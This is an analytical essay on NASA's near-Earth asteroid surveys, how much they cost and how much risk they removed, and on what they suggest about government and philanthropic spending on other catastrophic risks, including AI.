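# Asteroid surveys and planetary defense as a model for funding catastrophic-risk reduction

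## What the asteroid surveys did and what they cost

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's. Planetary defense means finding and tracking these objects, and deflecting any on course to hit Earth. Since 1998 NASA has paid for a search that has catalogued almost all the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, roughly the size at which an impact could ruin harvests worldwide.

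People who argue about catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, cite this search because it is a rare case of a government agency setting out to reduce such a risk, measuring its progress and largely succeeding. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill take it as proof that governments can cheaply manage existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses it to argue against the broader claim that nobody alive today can predictably affect the far future.

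### From a hypothesis to a search

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare in Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. The hypothesis made impacts look like a danger that could recur, and by the early 1990s Congress had asked NASA how to find dangerous asteroids faster.

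In 1992, a NASA workshop proposed a search for dangerous asteroids in *The Spaceguard Survey*. The workshop estimated that about 2,000 asteroids larger than 1 km crossed Earth's orbit and that astronomers knew of fewer than 10% of them. It proposed that several countries share the cost of six new telescopes, about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. In a simulation, this network found 91% of the dangerous large asteroids in 25 years. The budget covered only the search. The workshop wrote that deflecting an asteroid would cost far more, but would need to be considered only if the search found one on a collision course.

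Nobody built the network. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and leave dark scars as wide as Earth. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, Landis, Johnson and Fast credit the collision with much of the impetus for the search NASA eventually set up. Weeks after the collision, a House committee asked NASA to catalogue the large objects within ten years. The request appeared in a committee report on a bill, according to *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit of the program by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

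Documents from 1998 show that NASA had committed to searching for NEOs larger than 1 km, but they don't show that Congress ordered the search. On May 21 of that year Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, told a House subcommittee that NASA was committed to finding 90% of these objects within ten years. His statement, preserved as an appendix to NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), cites no law that required this, and the study itself says that NASA "formally embraced" the goal. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who testified at the same hearing, wrote less than three weeks later in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998) that NASA had "recently adopted" the goal from a 1995 report by a working group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker. Later accounts, however, often say that Congress ordered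 the search in 1998. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) calls it a congressional mandate, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* traces it to legislation from 1995.

So the Spaceguard Survey, as people came to call the effort, seems to have rested on a public promise that NASA made after years of prodding from one committee. Yeomans (2013), who managed NASA's NEO office, drew the same contrast in his own testimony between the 1998 goal, which NASA announced, and the later goal for asteroids of at least 140 meters, which the president signed into law. NASA missed the goal that had the force of law, which weakens the record as an example of Congress giving an order and NASA carrying it out.

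### How a catalogue lowers risk

A survey starts with repeated pictures of the same patch of sky. The Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii typically take four 45-second exposures about 20 minutes apart. Over that hour, an asteroid shifts against the background stars. The observers send its positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which compares them with known orbits and, if the object is new, publishes a rough orbit so that other observatories can find it again. An hour of motion fits a wide range of orbits, so months of later sightings are needed to narrow the range. Software called Sentry, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then projects the orbit forward and looks for possible collisions with Earth over the next 100 years.

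To judge a survey's progress, astronomers also have to estimate how many objects it has not found. They call the share found so far the survey's completeness, and they can estimate it by comparing a new search with the existing catalogue. If the new search finds 100 large asteroids and 93 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 93% complete. This method overestimates completeness when both searches miss the same asteroids. Objects that stay close to the Sun in the sky are hard to see with any telescope on the ground, and dark asteroids are hard to see with telescopes that rely on reflected sunlight. NASA's WISE space telescope could detect dark asteroids because it measured heat, and astronomers used its sample of at least 585 near-Earth objects to estimate the size of the whole population.

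An asteroid's size is also an estimate. A small pale asteroid and a large dark one can look equally bright, so astronomers who have only a brightness must assume how much light the surface reflects. According to the National Research Council, researchers raised the assumed average from 11% to 14%, and that change alone reduced the estimated size of a typical asteroid by at least a tenth.

The surveys improve estimates of the impact risk but do not change whether an asteroid will hit. Before the surveys, astronomers could estimate the risk only from the average interval between impacts. Yeomans puts that interval at about 700,000 years for asteroids larger than 1 km (other estimates range from 500,000 to 1 million), which gives a chance of about 1 in 7,000 in any one century. If astronomers find 93% of these asteroids and calculate that none of them will hit in the next hundred years, the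 remaining risk comes from the unseen 7%. The estimate then drops to about 1 in 100,000, provided that the unseen asteroids are no more likely to hit than the others. If one of the asteroids they found had been on a collision course, the same search would have raised the estimate to near certainty.

A survey saves lives only if it finds a threatening object and someone can act on the warning. According to NASA's 2003 study, a catalogue would probably give years or decades of notice, enough to deflect the object and spare both people and buildings, whereas detection days to months ahead would allow only an evacuation. No one tried deflection until 2022, when NASA's DART spacecraft changed a small asteroid's orbit by hitting it, as Fox, NASA's head of science, has told Congress.

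The 1992 workshop put the chance that any large asteroid would threaten Earth within the next century or two below 1%, and said the search would most probably find no impacts. When advocates say that the surveys cut the risk, they mean that the surveys lowered the rational estimate of the risk. The searchers have found no large asteroid on a collision course, so they have not yet prevented a large impact. The money was not wasted, just as money spent on a clear medical scan is not wasted, but the benefit has to be calculated using the risk as estimated before the search began.

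### Why a probability can rise before it vanishes

The first estimate of a newly discovered asteroid's orbit is always rough, so Sentry regularly finds objects with some small chance of impact. Astronomers rate these on the Torino Scale, adopted in 1999, which runs from 0 to 10 according to the probability and energy of an impact. A 0 means that the chance is negligible or the object is too small to do harm, and a 1 marks a routine discovery. Ratings from 2 to 4 call for closer attention from astronomers, those from 5 to 7 mark a serious but uncertain threat, and those from 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

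A telescope in Chile, part of the NASA-funded ATLAS network, found asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 meters across, enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032 had passed 1%, which for an object of that size means a rating of 3 on the Torino scale. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18. Within a week it had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent, and the rating went back to 0.

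It is easy to read the climb as mounting evidence for an impact followed by a reversal, but a climb of this kind is what one should expect from an asteroid that is going to miss narrowly. Early observations do not give a single predicted position for the date of the encounter. They give a long, thin strip of possible positions. Imagine a strip 1.3 million km long that has Earth, about 12,700 km wide, lying somewhere across it. If all positions along the strip are equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. Further observations shorten the strip to 420,000 km. If Earth still lies across it, Earth now takes up about 3% of the length, and the chance has tripled although nothing has happened to the asteroid. More observations shorten the strip again until, most of the time, Earth falls off the end of it and the chance drops to almost nothing. (The numbers are illustrative, and real strips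 have a denser middle.)

The estimates in such a sequence are unbiased. If a 1% chance of impact will either triple or fall to zero, it must triple one time in three, or 1% was the wrong estimate. About 97 of every hundred asteroids that reach 3% should miss. The Torino Scale can't convey this, because it is based on the current estimate and doesn't account for how soon better data will show whether the asteroid will hit.

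2024 YR4 was also far smaller than anything the Spaceguard Survey set out to find. In the 2003 study, damage from the smaller land impacts peaked for objects 50 to 100 meters across, and astronomers have catalogued only a small fraction of objects that size.

### What the surveys found

NASA reached its 1 km goal at the end of 2010, two years after the deadline, according to Landis and colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, reported in a 2013 review of asteroid risk that NASA had used WISE data in September 2011 to revise the estimated number of large near-Earth asteroids to 981, of which astronomers had found 911, or 93%. By 2014 the share was about 95%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, and later estimates have been at least that high. Newberry writes that the catalogue very probably includes every near-Earth asteroid of 10 km or more, the size that the Alvarez team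 blamed for the extinction of the dinosaurs.

The percentages are less certain than they look. The same 2014 audit counted 862 known asteroids of about 1 km or larger, down from 911 three years earlier, presumably because astronomers had revised some of the estimated diameters to below that size. In 2009 astronomers also unexpectedly found an object 2 to 3 km across that orbits the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets.

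The catalogue is much less complete for asteroids of at least 140 meters. Yeomans told Congress in April 2013 that astronomers had found about 25% of them, but the September 2014 audit reported NASA's own estimate as about 10%. The catalogue grew between those dates, so either the two figures use different estimates of the total or one of them is wrong. About ten years later, Landis and colleagues wrote that more than 60% remained undiscovered, and in 2025 NASA still estimated that less than half had been found. By then astronomers knew of 38,000 NEOs of all sizes, according to a Space Foundation account of a congressional hearing, but most are too small to count toward either goal.

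Writers on catastrophic risk quote a death toll more often than any other figure. Analysts calculate expected deaths per year by multiplying the toll of each kind of impact by its yearly probability and adding the results. In 1992 NASA estimated that an asteroid of 1 to 10 km could kill a quarter of humanity, which Newberry calculates as 1.9 billion people. Spread over 700,000 years, that comes to about 2,700 deaths a year, though in almost every year the actual number is zero. Rare disasters account for most of the expected deaths, so finding fewer than a thousand large asteroids could remove most of the total.

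The National Research Council's 2010 report, in a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy, put expected deaths from asteroid impacts at 91 a year, down from over 1,000. The astronomer Alan Harris calculated this on the assumption that surveys had found 85% of the large asteroids. The undiscovered 15% still carried about as much risk as all the smaller objects combined.

The council attributed the drop to the Spaceguard Survey, which accounts for most but not all of it. The estimated toll had earlier fallen from about 3,000 deaths a year to about 1,000 because scientists revised the number of large asteroids down and the size needed for a global disaster up. The council itself noted that the assessed hazard from mid-sized objects had also dropped, which was another revision rather than a result of finding asteroids. In a 2012 talk, Harris gave a fourfold drop, from 250 deaths a year to 64, compared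 with the council's elevenfold drop.

The treatment of tsunamis matters about as much. The 2003 study expected some 300 casualties a year to remain after 2008 and attributed 53% of them to waves from ocean impacts. For those waves, it used "casualties" as a proxy for property damage. Chapman assumed that only about one in ten people in a flooded zone would die, and he calculated 155 deaths a year from the same study.

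Yeomans told Congress that the near-term risk of a large asteroid arriving without warning had fallen by more than 90%. This is probably the most reliable claim, because it follows almost directly from the completeness figure and doesn't depend on assumptions about how many people an impact would kill.

### Why the cost figures differ

Newberry puts the program's total cost at about $70 million as of 2013, a figure he draws partly from a House hearing that year, and about $600 million by the time he wrote. MacAskill gives a less precise figure, in the hundreds of millions. Most of the disagreement arises because the totals cover different years and activities. NASA's annual budgets for NEO work are a good starting point for reconciling them.

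| Fiscal years | NASA's yearly spending on NEO work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 1998 | $1–1.5 million | NASA |
| 1998 | about $3 million | NASA |
| 2002–2009 | about $4 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2011–2013 | about $20 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |
| 2014 | $40 million | NASA Office of Inspector General |

If NASA kept spending at the 1998 level until 2001, the minimum Pilcher had promised, it had spent about $44 million by the end of fiscal 2009. The 2010 budget was presumably between $4 million and $20 million, so NASA had spent roughly $50 million to $65 million when it reached the 1 km goal. The $70 million figure is consistent with counting spending until soon afterwards, although Newberry warns that it may leave out some relevant costs.

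The auditors put the program's spending at about $100 million from 1998 to 2014 and found that about 7% of its funding went to studies of mitigation, which covers both deflection and evacuation. Nearly all of the $100 million therefore paid for finding asteroids, tracking them and working out their orbits and properties. NASA spent a good part of it after the 1 km goal, when it was looking for smaller objects.

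Newberry takes the $600 million figure from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000% in 10 years*, a 2019 article by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration. Growth of more than 4000% from $4 million implies a budget of more than $160 million a year, four times the 2014 level. NASA was building DART at the time and paying for it out of planetary defense money, so the $600 million very likely includes a large sum for deflection. Newberry nevertheless counts all of it as the "cost of detection efforts". If that is a mistake, it makes the surveys look more expensive than they were.

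If the auditors' numbers are right, MacAskill's figure of hundreds of millions can't be the cost of the 1 km goal alone. It must also include spending from later years or by other agencies.

Other agencies contributed a good deal. In 1998 NASA rejected the Shoemaker group's advice to build a dedicated 2-meter telescope, saying that upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough. *Asteroids* (1998), the NASA memo on that year's hearing, records that Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory warned that the funding was a third to a half too low. The upgrades were enough to meet the goal, but two years late. NASA refitted old and little-used telescopes, and LINEAR, the New Mexico search that made more than half of all NEO discoveries between 1998 and 2004, used telescopes and detectors that the Air Force had developed for tracking satellites. WISE, which supplied the 2011 census, was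 an astrophysics mission. NASA also expected to spend about $1 billion over a decade on spacecraft to asteroids and comets, which it counted as science.

For comparison, the 1992 plan, with its purpose-built telescopes, would have cost $300 million to $425 million over 25 years. The $70 million is best understood as what NASA spent in addition to what other programs had already spent on equipment.

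## The argument that asteroid surveys prove prevention can be cheap

Whether the right total is $70 million or $600 million, it is a small sum for a government. Several philosophers argue that if one catastrophic risk was so cheap to deal with, governments should be able to deal with others, including risks from AI.

### Ord's before and after

Toby Ord makes this argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. He compares the chance of an impact in an average century with the chance in the next century, given what the surveys have found.

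| Asteroid size | Estimated number | Share found | Chance of impact, average century | Chance of impact, next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km | about 920 | about 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| over 10 km | about 4 | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | under 1 in 150 million |

For asteroids of 1 to 10 km, the chance of an impact in the next century is 5% of the original risk, the share that comes from asteroids not yet found. For asteroids over 10 km, the 99% figure must express confidence that there isn't a fifth, since four are too few for it to be a count. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that astronomers can be confident because they can scan most of the sky, objects that large should be easy to see, and nobody has found a new one for a long time.

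Ord writes that no other existential risk is "as well handled" as asteroid impacts. The speed of the response also impressed him, since scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make craters, and NASA was looking for the dangerous ones within four decades.

Comparing asteroids with supervolcanoes shows how useful the surveys were. Toby Ord puts the chance that a supervolcanic eruption destroys humanity's prospects in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets together. He explained in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast about his book, that astronomers have been able to check whether a large asteroid is on its way, while the estimate for eruptions is hard to lower until scientists know more.

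### The comparison with AI

In the same book, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI that takes control of the future away from humanity. He told Wiblin and colleagues in March 2020 that he based the AI estimate on a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

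These estimates are personal judgments. *The Precipice* warns, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that they are meant only to "show the right order of magnitude". Ord also assumes that people will respond to the danger. If the world kept mostly ignoring these risks, he would raise his total for all of them from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3.

Ord also estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. By Dreier's figures, NASA's planetary defense budget had passed $160 million a year by then. So NASA alone was spending at least three times as much on a risk that Ord considered 100,000 times smaller.

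The spending figures in this comparison are now out of date. The blog post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put global AI safety spending in 2024 at just over $100 million. The best recent count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, updated on November 1, 2026. Its entries total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

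The 2026 sum is less reliable than the 2025 one. More than half of it is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for catastrophic risks of every kind. Another $250 million is Manifund's guess at what the OpenAI Foundation will give, and the foundation had not yet published a list of its AI grants. The sum also counts some money twice because funders give to one another. But it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research and most government spending, which *A genealogy of AI safety* says overtook philanthropy around 2023. Half a billion dollars for 2025 and one to two billion for 2026 seem fair estimates of the philanthropic part.

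AI safety donors now spend several times NASA's 2019 planetary defense budget. Relative to Ord's risk estimates, asteroids and comets still receive far more funding, at $160 million for their one-in-a-million risk compared with about $18,500 for each one-in-a-million of AI risk. But this measure makes any well-managed risk look overfunded, because success reduces the risk while spending continues. NASA's later spending was also mostly aimed at smaller asteroids, which threaten cities and regions rather than humanity's survival.

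### MacAskill's lesson

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes how people came to take the risk from asteroids seriously. He quotes Clark Chapman on the "giggle factor" that surrounded asteroids even after the Alvarez team had published, and David Levy's remark that the comet he co-discovered ended it. MacAskill calls Spaceguard "a huge success". He calculates that the risk of an extinction-level impact fell from 1 in 200 million a year to less than 1 in 15 billion, and says that a few hundred million dollars was enough to manage it appropriately. He considers engineered pathogens, advanced AI and nuclear war much greater dangers, but concludes from Spaceguard that "we have what it takes to manage risks to the extinction of humanity".

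The few hundred million dollars paid only for the search. MacAskill acknowledges that if astronomers had found an asteroid on course for Earth, the world would have had to devote "enormous resources" to deflecting it and to stockpiling food in case that failed. One might object that prevention was cheap only because the search found no such asteroid.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because searching first and paying for defenses only if necessary was cheap even counting the possible cost of the defenses. Suppose they would have cost $1 trillion. Before the search, the chance of needing them in the next century was about 1 in 6,000, so their expected cost was roughly $170 million, about as much as the search itself. The policy was cheap because an impact was unlikely and astronomers with telescopes could find out decades ahead whether one was coming.

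Ord draws a more cautious lesson than MacAskill. When Koehler asked whether other risks might go the same way, he answered that he was "not that optimistic", and said that the asteroid researchers had been a bit lucky with the comet and with two Hollywood films about impacts. (The films probably mattered less than the comet. They came out in 1998, four years after a House committee had asked for the catalogue.)

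### The price of a life

How cheap the surveys were depends on what they bought. Newberry calculates a cost per life saved:

cost per life = cost ÷ (P × D × A)

P is the chance of an impact in the next century, as estimated before the surveys. D is the number of deaths it would cause, and A is the chance that advance warning would avert them. For asteroids of 1 to 10 km, he uses a cost of $600 million, a P of 1 in 5,000, a D of 1.9 billion and an A of 1 in 20. This gives 380,000 expected deaths, of which warning would avert an expected 19,000, at a cost of about $31,600 per expected death averted.

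Newberry calls the 1 in 20 a "place-holder" and gives two reasons for not attempting an estimate: there is little evidence, since nobody has ever averted an impact, and a detailed discussion of deflection might help someone misuse it. The cost per life is inversely proportional to this chance. It would be about $3,200 if warning gave an even chance of averting the deaths, and about $158,000 if it gave 1 chance in 100.

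Most of that range is still cheap by the US government's own standards. Its agencies use a value of a statistical life, the sum they will spend to prevent one expected death, which Newberry puts at around $9 million. At that value, the surveys would have been worth $600 million even if a warning had given only a 1 in 5,700 chance of averting the deaths.

The conclusion also holds if only American lives are counted, although the United States paid most of the bill. About one person in 25 is American, so 760 of the 19,000 lives would be American, at a cost of $790,000 each. Discounting future lives at 3% a year, over a century in which the impact could come at any time, raises the cost per American life to about $2.5 million. The $600 million very likely includes money for DART. Using the $70 million that NASA had spent by 2013 instead lowers the worldwide cost to about $3,700 per life, close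 to the $3,500 that Newberry gives for the most effective charities.

He runs a second calculation for asteroids over 10 km, assuming that such an impact has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction. If humanity stays on Earth, he estimates that about 100 trillion people have yet to live, so D is 1% of that, or a trillion lives. With P at 1 in 1.5 million and A again at 1 in 20, the cost is $18,000 per life. If humanity spreads through the solar system, $1 saves around 500 million future lives.

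This calculation depends more on the placeholder than the first one did. A 10 km asteroid has about a thousand times the mass of a 1 km one. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction. Without new technology, warning would help mainly by giving people time to store food and build shelters.

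### Why future surveys look worse

Newberry then asks whether it would be worth spending another $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids. He estimates a cost of $75,000 per life saved for asteroids of 1 to 10 km and just under $1,800 for larger ones. Both figures are too low because they leave out factors that he included when he assessed the past.

For the first figure, Newberry multiplies the remaining 1 in 120,000 risk by 1.9 billion deaths and divides the cost by the result, about 16,000 lives. This assumes that a warning would save everyone. Including the 1 in 20 raises the figure to about $1.5 million per life. The second figure also leaves out the 1 in 20, and it drops his own 1% because he treats Ord's 1 in 150 million as the chance that an impact causes extinction, when it is the chance that an asteroid over 10 km hits Earth. Including both factors raises the second figure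 from $1,800 to $3.6 million.

| Calculation | Published cost per life | Cost with the missing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Past surveys, 1–10 km | $31,600 | same |
| Past surveys, over 10 km | $18,000 | same |
| Future surveys, 1–10 km | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Future surveys, over 10 km | $1,800 | $3.6 million |

Newberry labelled the report a working draft that probably contained errors, but these don't change his conclusion about past surveys. The first 95% of the job was cheaper than the rest will be. Future surveys would still cost less than $9 million per life saved, but on his assumptions they are nearly 50 times worse value than past ones for asteroids 1 to 10 km across, and hundreds of times worse than the best charities.

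### What prevention costs with deflection included

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical program to find and deflect asteroids. He assumed that it would cost $20 billion and halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. He also assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, the lifespan of *Homo erectus*, with a population of 10 billion. That puts 16 quadrillion years of human life at stake. Halving the risk would save an expected 8 billion of those years, so the program would cost $2.50 per year of life saved.

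Matheny's $2.50 per year of life comes to $200 per life, assuming a life lasts 80 years. That is about a ninetieth of Newberry's $18,000, even though Matheny's program costs 33 times as much. Two assumptions explain most of the difference, and neither Matheny nor Newberry had much evidence for the values they chose. Matheny assumes the program has a 50% chance of stopping the asteroid, while Newberry assumes 5%. Matheny also assumes an impact would certainly cause extinction, while Newberry puts the chance at 1%. With Newberry's values for both, Matheny's program would cost $200,000 per life.

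Most of the benefit in Matheny's result also comes from counting future generations. If only the 10 billion people alive at the time count, his program saves an expected 5,000 lives at $4 million each. That would still pass an ordinary government test, though no longer by a wide margin.

### Scaling the price up to AI

In 2013 Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, used the asteroid program to estimate what reducing AI risk might be worth. He and a skeptic were arguing online about how much AI safety research would have to promise to reduce extinction risk to deserve support, and a figure of 9% had come up. Shulman wrote that asteroid tracking had cost about $100 million and might "generously" have eliminated a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A 9% risk is 90,000 times as large, so eliminating it would be worth $9 trillion at the same rate.

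Shulman argued that 9% was far too high a threshold, and he was not proposing that anyone spend $9 trillion. Governments already spend billions of dollars a year on biodefense and nuclear nonproliferation, and he expected governments, large foundations and scientists to act for a much smaller reduction in risk.

The calculation's main assumption is that the rate people pay to reduce a small risk is also worth paying to reduce a much larger one, and there is little reason to believe that. People who pay $9 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is roughly what a $9 million value of a statistical life means, would not all pay $810,000 to avoid a 9% chance, since most of them don't have that much money. Governments have limits too, and $9 trillion was more than a tenth of the world's output in 2014. NASA's budget shows that the government was willing to pay a few million dollars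 a year for the search, but not how much more it would have paid.

The calculation also credits the whole $100 million to preventing extinction, although most of what NASA bought was protection from impacts that would kill a great many people but not everyone. As a result, AI safety wrongly appears more valuable if the asteroid surveys were less effective against extinction. On Newberry's figures (a 1 in 1.5 million chance of impact, a 1% chance that it causes extinction and a 1 in 20 chance of averting it), the surveys cut extinction risk by only 1 in 3 billion, less than Shulman allowed. NASA would then have paid 3,000 times as much for each unit of risk reduction, and a 9% cut would be worth $27,000 trillion.

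The estimated cost of reducing risk depends on which asteroid figures are used. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses planetary defense as a rough proxy for the cost of reducing risk from superintelligent AI. Starting from a yearly budget of $250 million for finding asteroids down to 140 meters and testing deflection, it estimates a cost of $58.1 billion a year for each 0.01% cut in extinction risk, or about $5 trillion by 2100. At Shulman's rate, the same cut is worth $10 billion in total. AI Impacts cautions that the cost of reducing one extinction risk may be a poor guide to the cost of reducing another.

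Shulman's reasoning is more persuasive when it is extrapolated less far. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects donors to give in 2026 is 18 times his $100 million, not 90,000 times. At his rate, that money would be well spent if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 19 in a million. For someone who shares Ord's estimate and counts all of it as extinction risk, that means lowering the chance from 10% to 9.998%.

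## The argument that governments pay too little even for asteroids

Ord and MacAskill take their lesson from the 1 km goal, which NASA reached. Congress set the next goal in a 2005 law, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020 but gave it no money for the work. By the deadline, astronomers had found fewer than half of these objects. Some economists and space advocates take this as a sign that governments spend too little even on a risk they understand well.

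### A law without a budget

According to *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010), NASA told Congress in 2007 that it expected two planned sky surveys to find 83% of the objects by 2026. Meeting the law's target of 90% by 2020 would cost another $800 million to $1 billion, for either a second large telescope on the ground or a dedicated one in space.

Two years later, the National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not asked for new funds and Congress had not provided any. NASA was paying for the search with money from other programs. Something similar had happened with the 1 km goal. A House committee gave the search $1.6 million for 1999, but later bills dropped the item after NASA had awarded multiyear grants.

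NASA's search budget stayed below $4 million a year for five years after the 2005 law, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier 2019). The five-year total was less than $20 million, or about 2% of the extra money NASA had said it needed. Open Philanthropy reported that by 2013, NASA was spending about $20 million a year, while finishing the search in 2030, ten years late, would cost $50 million a year.

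### What made the budget grow

Spending then rose from $3.7 million in 2009 to $157 million in 2019. The arguments for a search had not changed since 2005, so Dreier looks for a political explanation. He gives some credit to the National Research Council's 2010 report, but more to NASA's plans for astronauts.

In 2010 the Obama administration canceled a program to return people to the Moon and chose an asteroid as an interim destination. Its budget request that year also proposed a fivefold increase in funding for asteroid searches, partly because they might find places for astronauts to go. The next big increase, to $40 million in 2014, came with a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA never flew that mission, but the funding for searches stayed in place. A meteor that injured many people in Russia in February 2013 probably had little to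 do with the 2014 increase, since the White House had already settled on the figure.

The third increase paid for DART, the deflection test. Congress began funding it in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks Congress likely did so because a Maryland laboratory with no other planetary mission lined up was going to manage the test. His evidence is better for the first two increases, where NASA's budget documents mention astronauts, than for DART, where he infers the motive from the timing.

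Spacecraft account for most of the growth since 2014. The table's last two rows come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) and the others from Dreier.

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense, total | Largest spacecraft project | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | none | $3.7 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | none | $40.5 million |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, $98 million | $59 million |
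| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million | NEO Surveyor, $266.3 million | $37.9 million |
| 2028 (plan) | $81.0 million | NEO Surveyor, $37.1 million | $43.9 million |

"Everything else" includes the ground-based telescopes that have made most of the discoveries so far. NASA's 2026 request for this category was slightly less than it spent in 2014, even before adjusting for inflation.

### NEO Surveyor

NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to meet the 140-meter goal. NASA officials predicted in 2019 that it would do so 15 years sooner than telescopes on the ground.

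The project itself has had funding problems. Axios' *The asteroid threat gets real* (2022) reported that a budget cut had led to layoffs and a two-year delay, and that NASA had given no public explanation. The expected cost then rose from $600 million to $1.2 billion, and the launch slipped from 2026 to June 2028, according to Gizmodo's *NASA's Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*. The delay presumably caused some of the increase. NASA treats June 2028 as the latest acceptable date and has been aiming for 2027. NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

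Planetary defense has lately fared better than the rest of NASA's science. The White House's 2026 request would have cut planetary science by about a third, but it included slightly more for planetary defense than NASA had received two years earlier. Congress rejected the deep cuts. For 2027, the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by 23% and its science programs by 46%, according to Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. The House committee's bill would give NEO Surveyor $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). A Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, slightly more than in 2026. The full House had not yet passed its own bill as of mid-November, according to Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*.

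The United States now spends about $300 million a year on planetary defense, most of it on one telescope.

### What a government ought to pay

The astronomer Martin Rees once suggested spending $1 billion a year on planetary defense. Boslough (2019) reconstructs the figure by assuming that an impact every few million years kills a billion people, that each life is worth several million dollars, and that recovery costs ten years of world output. Dividing the total loss by the number of years between impacts gives roughly $1 billion a year.

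Rees gave this figure in 2015, when only about 5% of large asteroids were still uncatalogued, so the premium should have been nearer $50 million. NASA spent $40 million that year. Rees's method therefore suggests that the budget was about right for the remaining risk, although the calculation leaves out smaller asteroids.

The economist Charles Jones asks the same question about AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. It should keep shifting money to risk reduction until the last dollar does no more good there than it would if people consumed it. With s as the share of income spent on reducing the risk, this condition becomes:

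s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades, well below the median of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in a large survey. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, so the country should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP.

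The full model gives much larger numbers. In the main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result excludes future generations, and including one the size of today's population raises the share to 29.5%.

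Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was optimal in 65% of them, and the optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion, nearly a thousand times what NASA spends on planetary defense.

The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. It is also zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main scenario, or if the risk is 0.1%. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, and Jones draws his values evenly from almost the whole possible range. The 65% therefore depends on the ranges he chose and shouldn't be read as a 65% chance that the spending is worthwhile.

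Jones cites Matheny and the judge Richard Posner, both of whom had reached similar conclusions in similar ways. Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) also used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

### What governments actually pay

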